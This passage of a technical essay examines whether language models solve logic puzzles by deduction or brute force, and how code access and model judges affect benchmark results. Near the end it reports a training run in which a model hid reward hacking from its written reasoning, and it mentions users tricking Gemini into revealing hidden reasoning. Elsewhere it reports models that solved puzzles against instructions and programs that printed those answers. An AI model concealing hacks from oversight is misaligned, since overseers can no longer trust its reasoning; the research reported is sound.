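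Another kind of experiment gives some evidence of search. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) removed clues from 48 ZebraLogic puzzles until each had two, three or four solutions, then asked six open-weight models for any one of them. The models kept returning the same solution. It tended to be the one that a house-by-house search would reach first if it tried the values in the order the puzzle lists them. Reversing that order raised the share of answers giving the newly predicted solution by 30 to 52 percentage points. On more abstract puzzles, the solutions the models returned most matched a search that starts with whatever has the fewest options left more often than one that goes through the names in order. Constraint solvers have long used this fewest-options-first ordering, which makes pruning much more effective.

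Hou and Tang say that this describes the models' answers, not the computation inside them. It also has limited implications for ordinary puzzles. When several solutions fit, deduction can't choose among them, so even a model that had deduced everything possible would have to pick one, and working through the options in order is a natural way to do it. The same model might never need to search when the clues force a single answer.

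## Deciding whether the model may run code

The estimates so far assume that a model checks candidates by writing them out. A model that is allowed to run code can instead write one short program to check them. A simple Python loop checks roughly a million candidates a second, and a program in a compiled language such as C checks roughly a hundred million. For a grid with four houses and four attributes, writing out all 331,776 candidates at 40 tokens each would take about 13 million tokens, while a program of a few hundred tokens can check them in under a second.

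With code, puzzle size still limits brute force, but the limit is much higher. A puzzle with five houses and five attributes has 25 billion candidates, which the Python loop would take about seven hours to check and the C program about four minutes. With six of each, there are 1.4 × 10¹⁷ candidates, and the C program would need 44 years. A solver can usually finish even that puzzle in seconds because it doesn't go through every candidate.

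### One puzzle, two programs

He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, showed models a worked example before asking them to write code. In it, Arnold, Peter and Eric live in houses 1 to 3. Their lunches are spaghetti, grilled cheese and pizza, and their favourite colours are yellow, white and red, in some order. There are five clues:

1. The lovers of red and yellow are next-door neighbours.
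2. The spaghetti eater loves yellow.
3. The pizza eater lives next door to the lover of red.
4. Peter lives immediately to the left of the spaghetti eater.
5. Eric eats the spaghetti.

Each name, lunch and colour becomes a variable that holds a house number. The simplest program tries every arrangement:

```python
from itertools import permutations

for arnold, peter, eric in permutations([1, 2, 3]):
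    for spaghetti, cheese, pizza in permutations([1, 2, 3]):
        for yellow, white, red in permutations([1, 2, 3]):
            if (abs(red - yellow) == 1
                    and spaghetti == yellow
                    and abs(pizza - red) == 1
                    and peter == spaghetti - 1
                    and eric == spaghetti):
                print(arnold, peter, eric, spaghetti, cheese,
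                      pizza, yellow, white, red)
```

Each call to `permutations` lists the six ways of placing three things in three houses, so the nested loops produce all 216 candidates. The `if` tests the clues in order and rejects a candidate at the first clue it fails. One candidate satisfies every clue: Arnold has pizza and white in house 1, Peter has grilled cheese and red in house 2, and Eric has spaghetti and yellow in house 3. This brute-force search takes less than a thousandth of a second.

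The other approach is to state the clues as constraints and leave the search to a solver. He and Wang used a Python constraint library for this. With Z3, the program looks like this:

```python
from z3 import Ints, Solver, Distinct, Or

names = arnold, peter, eric = Ints("arnold peter eric")
lunches = spaghetti, cheese, pizza = Ints("spaghetti cheese pizza")
colours = yellow, white, red = Ints("yellow white red")

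s = Solver()
for group in (names, lunches, colours):
    s.add(Distinct(*group))
    for x in group:
        s.add(x >= 1, x <= 3)

s.add(Or(red == yellow + 1, red == yellow - 1))
s.add(spaghetti == yellow)
s.add(Or(pizza == red + 1, pizza == red - 1))
s.add(peter == spaghetti - 1)
s.add(eric == spaghetti)

s.check()
print(s.model())
```

The program declares nine unknowns, requires the three in each group to take different values from 1 to 3, and states the clues. It contains no instructions for finding the answer.

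The skill lies in writing the lines for the five clues, which are almost the same in both programs. The model has to translate "immediately to the left" as a house number exactly one lower, and allow a next-door neighbour to be on either side. It can write either program without working out any part of the solution, including the main deduction in this puzzle, that Eric cannot live in house 2. If he did, yellow would be in the middle, and red and pizza could only be in the end houses, which are not next door to each other.

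A mistranslated clue can be hard to spot. If the model reverses clue 4 and puts Peter to the right of the spaghetti eater, the program still finds exactly one solution, with Eric in house 1 and Arnold in house 3. This is the mirror image of the correct answer, and nothing in the output looks wrong. If the model instead reads "immediately to the left" as "somewhere to the left", two solutions fit. A model that asks for all solutions can then tell it made a mistake, because the puzzle should have only one.

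### Written reasoning against code on grid puzzles

He and Wang tested GPT-4o and the much smaller CodeLlama-13B on all 1,000 ZebraLogic puzzles, allowing up to ten attempts to fix syntax errors. They compared the results with published scores for models that reasoned in text, including GPT-4o, which had solved 28.2% of the puzzles that way. GPT-4o solved 38.1% when they only asked it for a Python program and 71.7% when they added the worked example to the prompt. Without the example, it tended to write its own solving procedure and skip steps. CodeLlama-13B solved 35.2% with the example, more than GPT-4o had solved by reasoning in text.

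The table gives the percentage solved for five of the grid sizes. All the programs come from prompts with a worked example.

| Houses × attributes | Candidates | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, text | GPT-4o, Python | GPT-4o, Prolog | CodeLlama-13B, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97.5 |
| 3 × 3 | 216 | 62.5 | 87.5 | 90 | 60 |
| 4 × 4 | 331,776 | 10 | 75 | 72.5 | 22.5 |
| 5 × 5 | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | 0 | 42.5 | 0 | 5 |
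| 6 × 6 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 0 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 |

The programs written in Prolog, a logic programming language, solved at least 65% of the puzzles on every grid size with up to 8 million candidates, but none on sizes with 191 million or more. The number of houses can't explain this drop, because there are grids with four, five and six houses on both sides of it. Most likely, the programs were generating whole candidates, testing them and running out of time. The Python programs, which used a library that backtracks when a clue fails, still solved 65% of the grids with four houses and six attributes, a size at which the Prolog programs solved none.

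Other solver-based systems have done better. In *Logic.py*, Kesseli, O'Hearn and Cabral (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B translate the ZebraLogic puzzles for a constraint solver, which raised its accuracy from 24.9% to 91.4%.

Skaisgiris and colleagues expressed the puzzles as exact cover problems. In an exact cover problem, each option covers some of the items in a list, and the solver must choose options so that every item is covered exactly once. Here each clue is an item, and its options are the ways of satisfying it. The clue about Peter above has two options: Peter in house 1 with spaghetti in house 2, or Peter in house 2 with spaghetti in house 3. The solver picks one option for each clue so that the choices are consistent. If it finds no solution, or more than one, the system prompts the model to revise its translation.

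The next table gives the percentage of ZebraLogic puzzles solved by two instruction-following Qwen3 models, alone and with this solver.

| Model | Small | Medium | Large | X-Large | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, alone | 97.8 | 85.7 | 48.0 | 6.0 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, with solver | 82.2 | 73.6 | 52.5 | 41.5 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, alone | 99.4 | 95.7 | 55.0 | 6.5 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, with solver | 98.4 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 88.5 | 95.0 |

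The solver lowers the 4B model's score by 16 points on Small puzzles and raises it by 35 points on X-Large ones, so its total is about the same with or without the solver. On Small puzzles, translating the clues is evidently harder for the 4B model than solving the puzzle. The 30B model translates well enough that its score on Small puzzles barely drops. The gains on large grids are probably somewhat inflated, since the models working alone had only 4,096 tokens.

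A solver is of little use to a model that can't write programs in the solver's language. *A Solver-in-the-Loop Framework for Improving LLMs on Answer Set Programming* tests this on 74 puzzles with 576 candidates each. Llama 3.3 70B solved 27.0% of the puzzles by reasoning in text and 31.1% by writing answer set programs, the kind of logic program that Szeider's agent wrote. Llama 3.1 8B solved none by writing programs.

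Training raised the 70B model's score substantially, to 55.4%. The researchers had the model write several versions of each piece of code, kept those that still allowed the correct solution, and trained it on them. The score reached 66.8% when the solver also compared five versions of the code for each clue during the test and favoured the one that left the fewest solutions without causing an error or a contradiction. This comparison works on half-finished programs because adding a constraint can only remove solutions. A version of the same Llama model trained to reason at length scored 59.5% without a solver.

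### Two experiments in which code did worse

In *SymStep*, Usmanova, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku to write a complete Z3 program for each of 14 grid puzzles, and it solved none of them. The largest puzzle has 14,400 candidates, so a correct brute-force or Z3 program would have finished almost immediately. The model had only one call per puzzle and couldn't see an error message and try again, so a single mistake was enough to make it fail.

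That may not be the whole explanation, because Haiku also scored 0 out of 14 when it reasoned step by step in text. It also scored zero on 35 small ZebraLogic puzzles, whether it reasoned step by step or answered directly. These scores are suspiciously low, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved every puzzle of the smallest of those sizes in the published results that He and Wang used. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that their answer-reading software missed Claude Sonnet's longer answers, so Sonnet's baseline scores were also zero. They report no such fault for Haiku, but it would be worth checking for one.

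They call the one-shot method Logic-LM, after an earlier system. Skaisgiris and colleagues also tested Logic-LM, using a prompt written for grid puzzles, and Qwen3-30B solved 83% of ZebraLogic. The zero is therefore weak evidence against solver code in general, but it does show that a builder who allows code should let the model run it, read the errors and correct them.

*PUZZLEPLEX* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared models that played puzzles move by move with models that wrote a program to play them. On the easier single-player puzzles without chance elements, DeepSeek-R1's average score fell from 0.64 to 0.33 out of 1 when it had to write a program. Across all the puzzles, 54% of its program runs ended normally. Nearly all the others failed because of syntax errors, crashes or code that didn't follow the instructions.

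This was harder to program than the grid puzzles because one program had to handle every instance of a game. Taking the best of 32 programs recovered much of the loss, raising DeepSeek-R1's score to 0.53. Gemini 2.5 Pro's best program scored 0.68, well above the 0.44 it got by playing. Models have become much better at programming since then.

### Models that solve the puzzle before writing the program

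Models that can use code don't need to deduce the answer themselves, but they often do. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models to write programs for ZebraLogic, scheduling and block-stacking problems. The prompt told the models to leave the solving to the program, but in 85% of the attempts the model still tried out or eliminated values in its written reasoning, and in 77% it reached a complete answer there.

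Most of the programs then computed the answer from scratch, but 9% of those that ran took at least part of it from the reasoning, and 47 programs simply printed it. Such programs passed the test when the answer in the reasoning was right, so a score obtained with code can include some solving that the model did without code.

Warnings in the prompt reduced this behaviour by only about a quarter. Amonkar and colleagues achieved a much larger reduction by replacing names, times and places with placeholders such as "Person1" and "T1", and supplying the real values only when the program ran. This cut the amount of solving in the written reasoning by 97%, with no loss of accuracy.

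They tried this only on two kinds of scheduling problem, and it would not transfer directly to grid puzzles. A meeting can't be scheduled without the actual times, but a grid puzzle can be solved with placeholders, because "Person3 eats Lunch1" is as useful a clue as "Eric eats the spaghetti".

### Ban code, allow it, or test both

A builder who wants evidence of deduction should ban code. If the model may run programs, brute force succeeds on large grids too, and the likelihood ratio for deduction over brute force falls back towards 1. Making the grid bigger helps only once the program runs out of time, and a program that prunes its search may never run out. A ban doesn't help on small puzzles, because the model can brute-force them without code.

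The argument against banning code is that people seldom use models without it for this kind of work. Someone who needs a timetable wants one that satisfies the constraints, and using a solver is a sensible way to produce it. A test of how well a model does such work should therefore test the model and its tools together.

The 100 most difficult problems in *HyperLogic* have too many possibilities for a model to list in its reasoning, and no model solved more than 16% of them by answering directly. With a sandbox, an isolated computer on which they could write and run code, the seven models solved between 21% and 56%. Most of them relied on ordinary Python, and their programs commonly still used brute force, listing candidates and filtering them with handwritten rules.

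Allowing code can also change how models compare. *MathConstraint* (2026), a set of automatically generated combinatorial problems, includes results for the same problems with and without Python. With Python, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 51.7% to 72.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 18.5% to 70.5%, which narrowed the gap between them from 33.2 points to 2.4. Brute-force loops made up 60% of Sonnet's calls to Python. The scores without Python would mislead someone choosing between these models for a job that allows code.

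If the budget allows, it is best to run the same puzzles with and without code and report both scores by puzzle size. A large gain from code suggests that the model understood the clues but couldn't manage the search in text. If code lowers the score, as it did for Qwen3-4B on small grids, the model is probably struggling to translate the clues into code. The builder can also limit how long programs run. A ten-second limit stops a simple loop over billions of candidates but leaves a solver plenty of time for most grid puzzles.

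### What to state in a results table

"No tools" should mean that the model had no way to run code, which is stricter than telling it not to in the prompt. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of 23,777 puzzles written by people, is a good example. It disabled tools, confirmed that no tool description reached the model, and logged the number of tool requests for every answer, which was always zero. In 15 answers, Claude models wrote what looked like a tool call as ordinary text, but nothing ran.

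When code is allowed, the table should say what the model could run and for how long. HyperLogic provides the necessary details, which fit into a few columns along with the percentage of hard problems solved:

| Condition | Available to the model | Limits | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | One call, no tools | 3 hours | 13.7 | 4.0 | 9.3 |
| Sandbox | Command line, internet, any solver it can import | 3 hours, 2 processor cores, 10 GB of memory | 40.3 | 41.3 | 26.0 |
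| Sandbox and library | The same, plus a logic modelling library and its manual | The same | 45.7 | 43.0 | 20.0 |

A note should name the software that connected the model to the sandbox, because it can affect the score. Here it was Codex for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Code for the other two. It should also include whether the model saw error messages, how many retries it had and whether the prompt contained a worked translation. In He and Wang's experiment, adding a worked translation alone nearly doubled GPT-4o's score with Python.

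If a results table doesn't mention code, the reader should first check how the researchers accessed the model. Chat applications often let models run programs even when the user hasn't asked them to. Math Misery?'s *Can your AI solve this HexSum (5, 20) Maze puzzle?* (2026) used an ordinary web chat to give Claude Fable 5.1 a number maze with 90 cells to fill. The prompt asked for a solution without mentioning programming, but the model wrote a C program and returned a valid path. The final answer alone would not have shown that a program found it.

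It helps to ask next for the log of tool calls. Internet access also matters, because a model that can search the web may find a published puzzle's answer. If the researchers can't say whether the model could run code, it is safest to assume that it could, in which case a correct answer on a huge grid is no evidence against brute force.

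## Looking for brute force in written solutions

A log of tool calls shows whether a model used a program to search for the answer. When a model had no tools, the main record of its method is the text it wrote. A reader can see if the model listed candidates there, but the lack of a list is much weaker evidence that the model did not search, because the written solution may leave out most of the work.

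### What to look for

The clearest sign of brute force is a list of complete candidate solutions, each tested and rejected on its own. *Creativity or Brute Force?* (Han, Xia and colleagues, 2025) lists three other signs: code, guess and check, and calculations that no person could feasibly do.

In a deduction, each line states a new fact and the clues that force it, and later lines rely on that fact. One way to tell deduction from brute force is to cross out a line and check whether the later lines still make sense. They will if the line rejected a candidate, but some later line will lose its support if the line stated a deduced fact.

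A case split is not brute force, as explained earlier. Neither is checking the finished answer against every clue, which careful solvers do regardless of method.

A written solution can also refer to a long search in only a few words. In one of Han and colleagues' puzzles, Sandy and Sue each have a whole number of dollars, at most a million. Two clues imply that their amounts are in the ratio 5 to 7, and the third is that moving the first digit of Sue's amount to the end gives Sandy's. OpenAI's o3 worked out the ratio and then wrote that "a direct check" gives $384,615 and $538,461. There are 142,857 pairs of amounts in that ratio, far too many to check by hand.

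When the prompt discouraged brute force, the model found a shortcut. Suppose Sue's amount has $n$ digits, starting with $d$ and continuing with the number $R$. Sue then has $d \times 10^{n-1} + R$ dollars and Sandy has $10R + d$. Putting these into the ratio gives

$$65R = d\,(5 \times 10^{n-1} - 7),$$

so the right-hand side must be divisible by 65. With six digits and $d = 5$ it is, and $R$ is 38,461.

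Han and colleagues say that o3 checked every possible value in its first attempt, but the phrase "a direct check" doesn't establish that. The model may have tried only a few values, or recognised the digits, which are the repeating decimals of 5/13 and 7/13.

### Four students and their grades

Another of their puzzles has only 24 candidates. Jack, Jean, Lucy and Paul each get a different grade from A to D, and seven clues hold:

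1. If Jack gets an A, Lucy gets a D.
2. If Lucy gets a C, Jack gets a D.
3. Jack gets a better grade than Paul.
4. If Jean does not get an A, Jack gets a C.
5. If Lucy gets a B, Paul does not get a D.
6. If Lucy gets an A, Paul gets a B.
7. If Jean does not get a B, neither does Paul.

Here is an invented solution by brute force:

> The grades are listed in the order Jack, Jean, Lucy, Paul. ABCD breaks clue 1. ABDC breaks clue 4. ACBD breaks clue 1. ACDB breaks clue 4. ADBC breaks clue 1. ADCB breaks clue 1. BACD breaks clue 2. BADC satisfies every clue, so that is the answer.

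And here is an invented solution by deduction:

> Suppose Jean did not get the A. Then Jack got the C (clue 4) and Paul, who did worse, got the D (clue 3). Jean must have the B, so Lucy has the A. But then Paul has the B (clue 6), which is impossible. So Jean got the A. If Jack had the C, Paul would have the D and Lucy the B, which clue 5 forbids. Jack can't have the D, because he beat Paul, so he has the B. Lucy can't have the C, because Jack doesn't have the D (clue 2). She has the D, and Paul has the C.

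In the brute-force solution, the solver tests eight complete candidates, and rejecting one never helps with the next. The solver cites clue 1 four times without noticing that it rules out every case in which Jack has an A and Lucy doesn't have a D. The deductive solution also uses suppositions, two of them, but rejecting the one about Jean removes 18 of the 24 candidates at once.

Many solutions mix deduction with brute force. A model might prove that Jean got the A and then list the six ways to assign the other grades. A yes-or-no label loses this information, so it is better to record how many complete candidates the solution tests and how many there were at the start, here up to six out of 24. If the list would grow quickly in a larger puzzle of the same kind, the solution depends on brute force even though it starts with a deduction. When candidates have a fixed format, as they do here,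 a short program can count them in the text.

### The Brainteaser study

Han and colleagues built their benchmark, Brainteaser, from the puzzles that users of the website Braingle rated hardest. They took 250 from each of two categories, and students from a mathematics club removed the ambiguous ones, leaving 242 mathematics puzzles and 236 logic puzzles. Each puzzle comes with a human solution.

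Seven models attempted the puzzles with four prompts. The plain prompt asked for full reasoning. The "ban" prompt added a warning that brute force, guess and check or unnecessary code would earn no credit. The other two prompts were the same as these, but with a hint about the particular puzzle. o3 then read every solution, including its own, and answered 1 if the solution used brute force or guess and check and 0 otherwise.

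The table shows the percentage of solutions that o3 labelled as brute force, calculated by adding up figures from their appendix. Each cell gives mathematics first, then logic. The Qwen and Llama models are smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Plain | Ban | Hint | Ban and hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 36.4 / 22.8 | 35.6 / 25.6 | 38.4 / 20.8 | 35.6 / 26.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 37.6 / 37.6 | 34.0 / 37.2 | 38.0 / 37.2 | 37.6 / 37.2 |
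| Llama 70B | 33.6 / 30.4 | 32.8 / 30.4 | 28.4 / 32.4 | 32.4 / 25.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.8 / 38.8 | 38.4 / 40.0 | 38.0 / 34.8 | 35.6 / 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.0 / 16.5 | 17.6 / 14.8 | 21.2 / 13.2 | 14.4 / 12.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.1 / 21.2 | 20.0 / 18.9 | 20.5 / 19.7 | 17.4 / 17.8 |
| o3 | 13.0 / 17.9 | 6.3 / 12.9 | 9.9 / 9.4 | 6.9 / 6.0 |

o3 labelled 13.2% of the human solutions in mathematics and 10.0% of those in logic as brute force, so brute force may be the right method for some of these puzzles. But about three quarters of DeepSeek-V3's brute-force solutions in mathematics were to puzzles that the human had solved another way.

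These rates include wrong solutions. Qwen 1.5B solved only 4% of the logic puzzles with the plain prompt, so its 22.8% rate is based mostly on failed attempts.

### Whether prompts and hints help

Han and colleagues write in their analysis that the ban consistently reduces brute force, though to a limited extent, and they call prompting a powerful mechanism. In their conclusion, however, they write that simply discouraging brute force has minimal benefit.

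The results for most models fit the conclusion better. Telling models not to use brute force lowered the rate by an average of 3.0 percentage points in mathematics and 0.8 in logic, and two models used slightly more of it on logic puzzles. With 250 puzzles, a rate near 37% has a standard error of about three points, so many of these changes could be noise. The exception is o3, whose rate in mathematics fell by half.

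Hints alone lowered the rate by an average of 1.6 points in mathematics and 2.5 in logic. Combining a hint with the ban lowered it by nearly four points in each. The paper says the combination gave the greatest reduction for every model, but its table contradicts this. Llama 70B's rate in mathematics was lower with the hint alone, and Qwen 1.5B's rate in logic rose by four points with both.

### Which puzzles attract brute force

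The type of puzzle matters more than the prompt. These are the percentages for some of the categories with the plain prompt:

| Category | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mathematics* | | | | |
| Arithmetic | 85.0 | 35.0 | 62.5 | 26.3 |
| Special numbers | 65.5 | 48.3 | 42.9 | 35.7 |
| Number theory | 37.1 | 25.7 | 34.3 | 11.8 |
| Algebra | 22.8 | 8.8 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
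| Geometry | 20.8 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| *Logic* | | | | |
| Wordplay | 86.7 | 53.3 | 71.4 | 58.3 |
| Two-dimensional layouts | 63.6 | 31.8 | 27.3 | 16.7 |
| Liars | 41.2 | 41.2 | 29.4 | 50.0 |
| Designing a procedure | 21.1 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Some of these groups are small, with only 15 wordplay puzzles and 17 about liars, so a single solution can change a group's figure by six points or more.

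Arithmetic puzzles often ask for a number with certain properties, so trying numbers is an obvious approach. Combining hints with the ban on brute force made some models use it much less on these puzzles. DeepSeek-R1's rate of brute force fell from 35% to 5%, and Gemini's from 62.5% to 18.8%. The paper's text says that DeepSeek-V3's rate fell to 40%, but its table lists 80%.

The liar puzzles resemble knights and knaves. A typical one has about 180 candidates. Checking them all at 40 tokens each would take about 7,300 tokens, which is within the study's limit of 10,000, so a model could have solved these puzzles by brute force. With a hint and the ban, o3's rate on them fell from 50% to 6%.

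The two-dimensional puzzles typically have around 10¹⁵ candidates, too many for DeepSeek-V3 to have enumerated, yet o3 labelled nearly two thirds of its solutions to them as brute force. DeepSeek-V3 must have been guessing and repairing, or searching with heavy pruning. The label doesn't distinguish these methods from full enumeration, but a builder who wants to know whether a model's method would work on larger puzzles needs to.

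### Do models search because they miss the insight?

Han and colleagues tested whether models use brute force when the cleverer solution is too hard for them. They asked each model to summarise the human solution and had o3 judge whether the summary was adequate. They report that models used brute force more often on the puzzles whose solutions they couldn't summarise, and suggest that the same barrier causes both the brute force and the inadequate summaries.

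The figures only weakly support the idea that models use brute force more often when they cannot adequately summarise the solution. Seven models and four prompts give 28 comparisons for each set of puzzles. In mathematics, brute force was more common after an inadequate summary in 20 comparisons, less common in five and equal in three. In logic, it was more common in 15 and less common in 13, about what chance would give. With the plain prompt, DeepSeek-R1 used brute force on 20% of the mathematics puzzles whether or not it could summarise the solution.

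One case study shows how a model can overlook a shortcut in a clue. The puzzle asks for a six-digit number, and three of its clues are:

- The digits add up to the number formed by the last two digits.
- The first two digits have the same sum as the last two.
- Add the number to five rearrangements of itself, which the clue describes at length. The first and last digits of the total are the last two digits of the number, in some order.

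The six numbers in the long clue are the six rotations of the original, so each digit appears once in every position. Their total is therefore 111,111 times the sum of the digits. If that sum has digits X and Y, the total starts with X and ends with Y as long as X + Y is less than 10. Given the clue about the digit sum, the long clue means only that the last two digits add up to less than 10.

o3 left this clue until the end and didn't notice the simplification. It wrote out the rotations of 416723 and added them up to get 2,555,553, which starts with 2 and ends with 3 as required. Han and colleagues call the long clue by far the most informative and suggest that o3 put it off because it was wordy.

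The order in which o3 used the clues probably hurt its search less than the paper implies. Of the 900,000 six-digit numbers, 717 satisfy the two short clues, and the long clue still leaves 502 of them. But o3 did miss the shortcut, which is to check two digits instead of adding six numbers.

### When stronger models fail by searching

Liang and colleagues, whose benchmark HardcoreLogic makes familiar puzzles harder or stranger, looked at wrong answers only. They sampled 50 from each of four models and sorted them into six categories:

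- **Misunderstanding:** the model misread the puzzle.
- **Misapplied method:** it understood the puzzle but used an unsuitable, often more familiar, approach.
- **Brute force:** it attempted an exhaustive search of a space that was too large.
- **Factual error:** it invented a fact or an inference along the way.
- **Over-verification:** it reached the right answer in its reasoning but didn't give it.
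- **Infinite repetition:** it got stuck repeating itself.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each chose a category, and the majority decided. People stepped in only when all three disagreed.

Liang and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more prone to brute-force errors. If their chart follows the order of its legend, brute force accounts for 14 of the 50 errors by gpt-oss-120b, 14 by Qwen3-235B, 2 by Kimi-K2 and 16 by MiniMax-M1. But MiniMax-M1 was the weakest of all the models they tested, so these figures don't show brute-force errors increasing with strength. Kimi-K2 stands out because it was the only one of the four not trained to reason at length before answering, and a model that skips steps rarely gets far enough into a search to run out of room.

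Even if their conclusion is right, it doesn't contradict Han and colleagues' finding that stronger models use brute force less, because the two studies calculate different percentages. Suppose a strong model tries brute force on 10 of 100 puzzles and fails on 8 of those 10. It also fails on 12 others for other reasons, so brute force accounts for 8 of its 20 failures, or 40%. A weak model tries brute force on 20 of the puzzles and fails on 12 of those 20. It also fails on 48 others, so brute force accounts for 12 of its 60 failures, or 20%. The strong model uses brute force half as often, but brute force accounts for twice the share of its failures because it makes so few other mistakes.

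Many Brainteaser puzzles can be solved with an insight that makes a search unnecessary, whereas HardcoreLogic includes puzzles with enormous candidate spaces and no guaranteed shortcut. On those puzzles, even a capable model may have to search.

### How far to trust a model as judge

Han and colleagues checked o3's judgements of whether answers were correct on 20 solutions from each model, and o3 was right every time. They report no such check of the brute-force label, which is much harder to judge. Comparing an answer with the reference solution is fairly mechanical, but readers may disagree about how much trial and error counts as a brute-force search.

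A related exercise in the same study suggests that models make such distinctions differently. Han and colleagues had both o3 and DeepSeek-R1 divide human solutions to 28 of the hardest mathematics puzzles into steps and mark each step as creative or routine. Both found an average of 7.8 steps, but o3 marked 2.1 of them as creative and DeepSeek-R1 marked 3.9. On one puzzle, DeepSeek-R1 marked the statement of the final answer as creative.

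Counting steps doesn't help find brute force either. As instructed, o3 treated examining all the candidates as a single step, so a search through hundreds of them could look as short as one deduction.

Liang and colleagues measured agreement among their three judges with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement on the errors in HardcoreLogic was moderate, at 0.43. GPT-5's agreement with the final labels was much higher, at 0.81, but its own vote helped decide those labels.

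The judges agreed less on whether a model that correctly called a puzzle unsolvable had found a real contradiction or had just failed to find an answer. Kappa was 0.27 overall and about zero for two of the four models. Kappa can be low when nearly all cases fall under one label, but these results give little reason to trust a single judge.

A model judge can do better if researchers test it on the label they need. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used GPT-4o to find where a model changed strategy partway through its reasoning. On a set of mathematics problems, its labels agreed with the majority view of human readers with a kappa of 0.79. They also varied the wording of the judge's prompt and counted doubtful cases as no change.

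For brute force, a builder could have two people label a couple of hundred solutions without knowing which model wrote them, and then compare the judge's labels with theirs. It is important to measure false alarms separately from missed cases, because false alarms matter most when brute force is rare. If the judge detects a share $h$ of the brute-force solutions and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, then

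$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{h - f}.$$

The measured rate of brute-force solutions for o3 in mathematics is 13%. If the judge detects 80% of brute-force solutions and wrongly flags 5% of the others, the true rate is about 11%. If it wrongly flags 10% of the others, the true rate is about 4%.

### Work that the reader never sees

A judge can only label the text it receives, so it can't detect brute force in a response that gives only the final answer. Han and colleagues mention that many of DeepSeek-R1's responses were like this, so they left that model out of their step counts. But a reply they print from the distilled Llama 70B includes the model's rambling private reasoning.

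Some models may do their brute-force search in separate reasoning that doesn't appear in the written solution, which could explain much of the difference between the models. The three with the lowest brute-force rates, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3, all reason separately before writing their answer. DeepSeek-V3 doesn't, and it has the highest rate in mathematics, although it is the same size as DeepSeek-R1 and more accurate than any of the distilled models. Among the distilled models, going from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters barely changes the rate in mathematics. Another possible explanation is that the stronger models search less.

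Missing answers add to the uncertainty about o3. Han and colleagues ignored empty responses, and o3's percentages for the math puzzles with the plain prompt are consistent with a total of only 199 puzzles, not the full 250. Its brute-force rate of 13% would be 10% if none of the 51 missing attempts had used brute force and 31% if all of them had.

Companies often withhold a model's reasoning or replace it with a summary. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users complained that Gemini's detailed reasoning had disappeared from AI Studio, Google's site for developers. One user reported many ways of tricking the model into revealing it, but reasoning obtained this way is a poor basis for a test.

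A model may write a complete and valid proof after finding the answer by search. It could find the students' grades by testing eight candidates and then write the deduction about Jean, which is easier to construct once the answer is known. People often write up mathematics this way. Grading each step is still useful because it tests whether the model can justify its answer, but it doesn't show how the model found it.

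### Penalties can hide the method

A model trained to avoid writing anything that looks like brute force may learn to keep using brute force but leave it out of the text. Google has seen this happen with another kind of shortcut, reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without properly doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalized such shortcuts in the model's written reasoning.

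Mentions of hacking fell by 61%, but the share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. Features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, so counting mentions would have made the problem seem to shrink while it grew. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention hacking less.

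This was a small run, separate from any model Google released. Reward hacking is not the same as brute force, but the risk is similar because in both cases the penalty depends on what the model writes. Han and colleagues didn't train the models and only threatened, in a prompt, to withhold credit for brute force, but their ban may also have changed what the models wrote more than how they worked. Cheng also notes that some models are good at controlling their written reasoning, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at it than any other current model.

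Even when a model's reasoning is hidden, a builder can usually learn its length, because most providers report how many tokens the model used. As with the ZebraLogic results, if the total is too small to write out every candidate, the model didn't enumerate them all, but it may have used a search with pruning.

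## Testing for brute force by varying the puzzle

A builder who can't see a model's reasoning can still change the puzzle and measure how accuracy and token count respond. The most useful test separately varies the number of candidates and the number of clues a solver must combine to reach the answer, since the two usually grow together. Enumeration takes more steps as the candidates multiply, even if the answer follows from two clues, while deduction takes more steps only when it needs more clues.

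### Measuring proof depth

Proof depth is the smallest number of clues that a solver must combine to establish or refute a claim. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, devised a version of this measure to study when models give in to a user who insists on a wrong answer. For a puzzle with a set of clues $C$ and a false claim $a$, they define

$$\min\nolimits_k(a) = \min\{\,|S| : S \subseteq C,\ S \cup \{a\} \text{ has no solution}\,\}.$$

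The depth of a false claim is the smallest number of clues that together contradict it, and the depth of a true claim is the depth of its denial. The rule that each value belongs to exactly one house always applies and doesn't count as a clue.

The ZebraLogic puzzle about Eric, Peter and Arnold has questions of every depth from 1 to 5. These are its clues again, in shortened form:

1. Arnold is not in house 1.
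2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer is not in house 1.
4. The cook is immediately to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold drinks water.
6. The milk drinker is not in house 2.

| Question | Answer | A smallest sufficient set of clues | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
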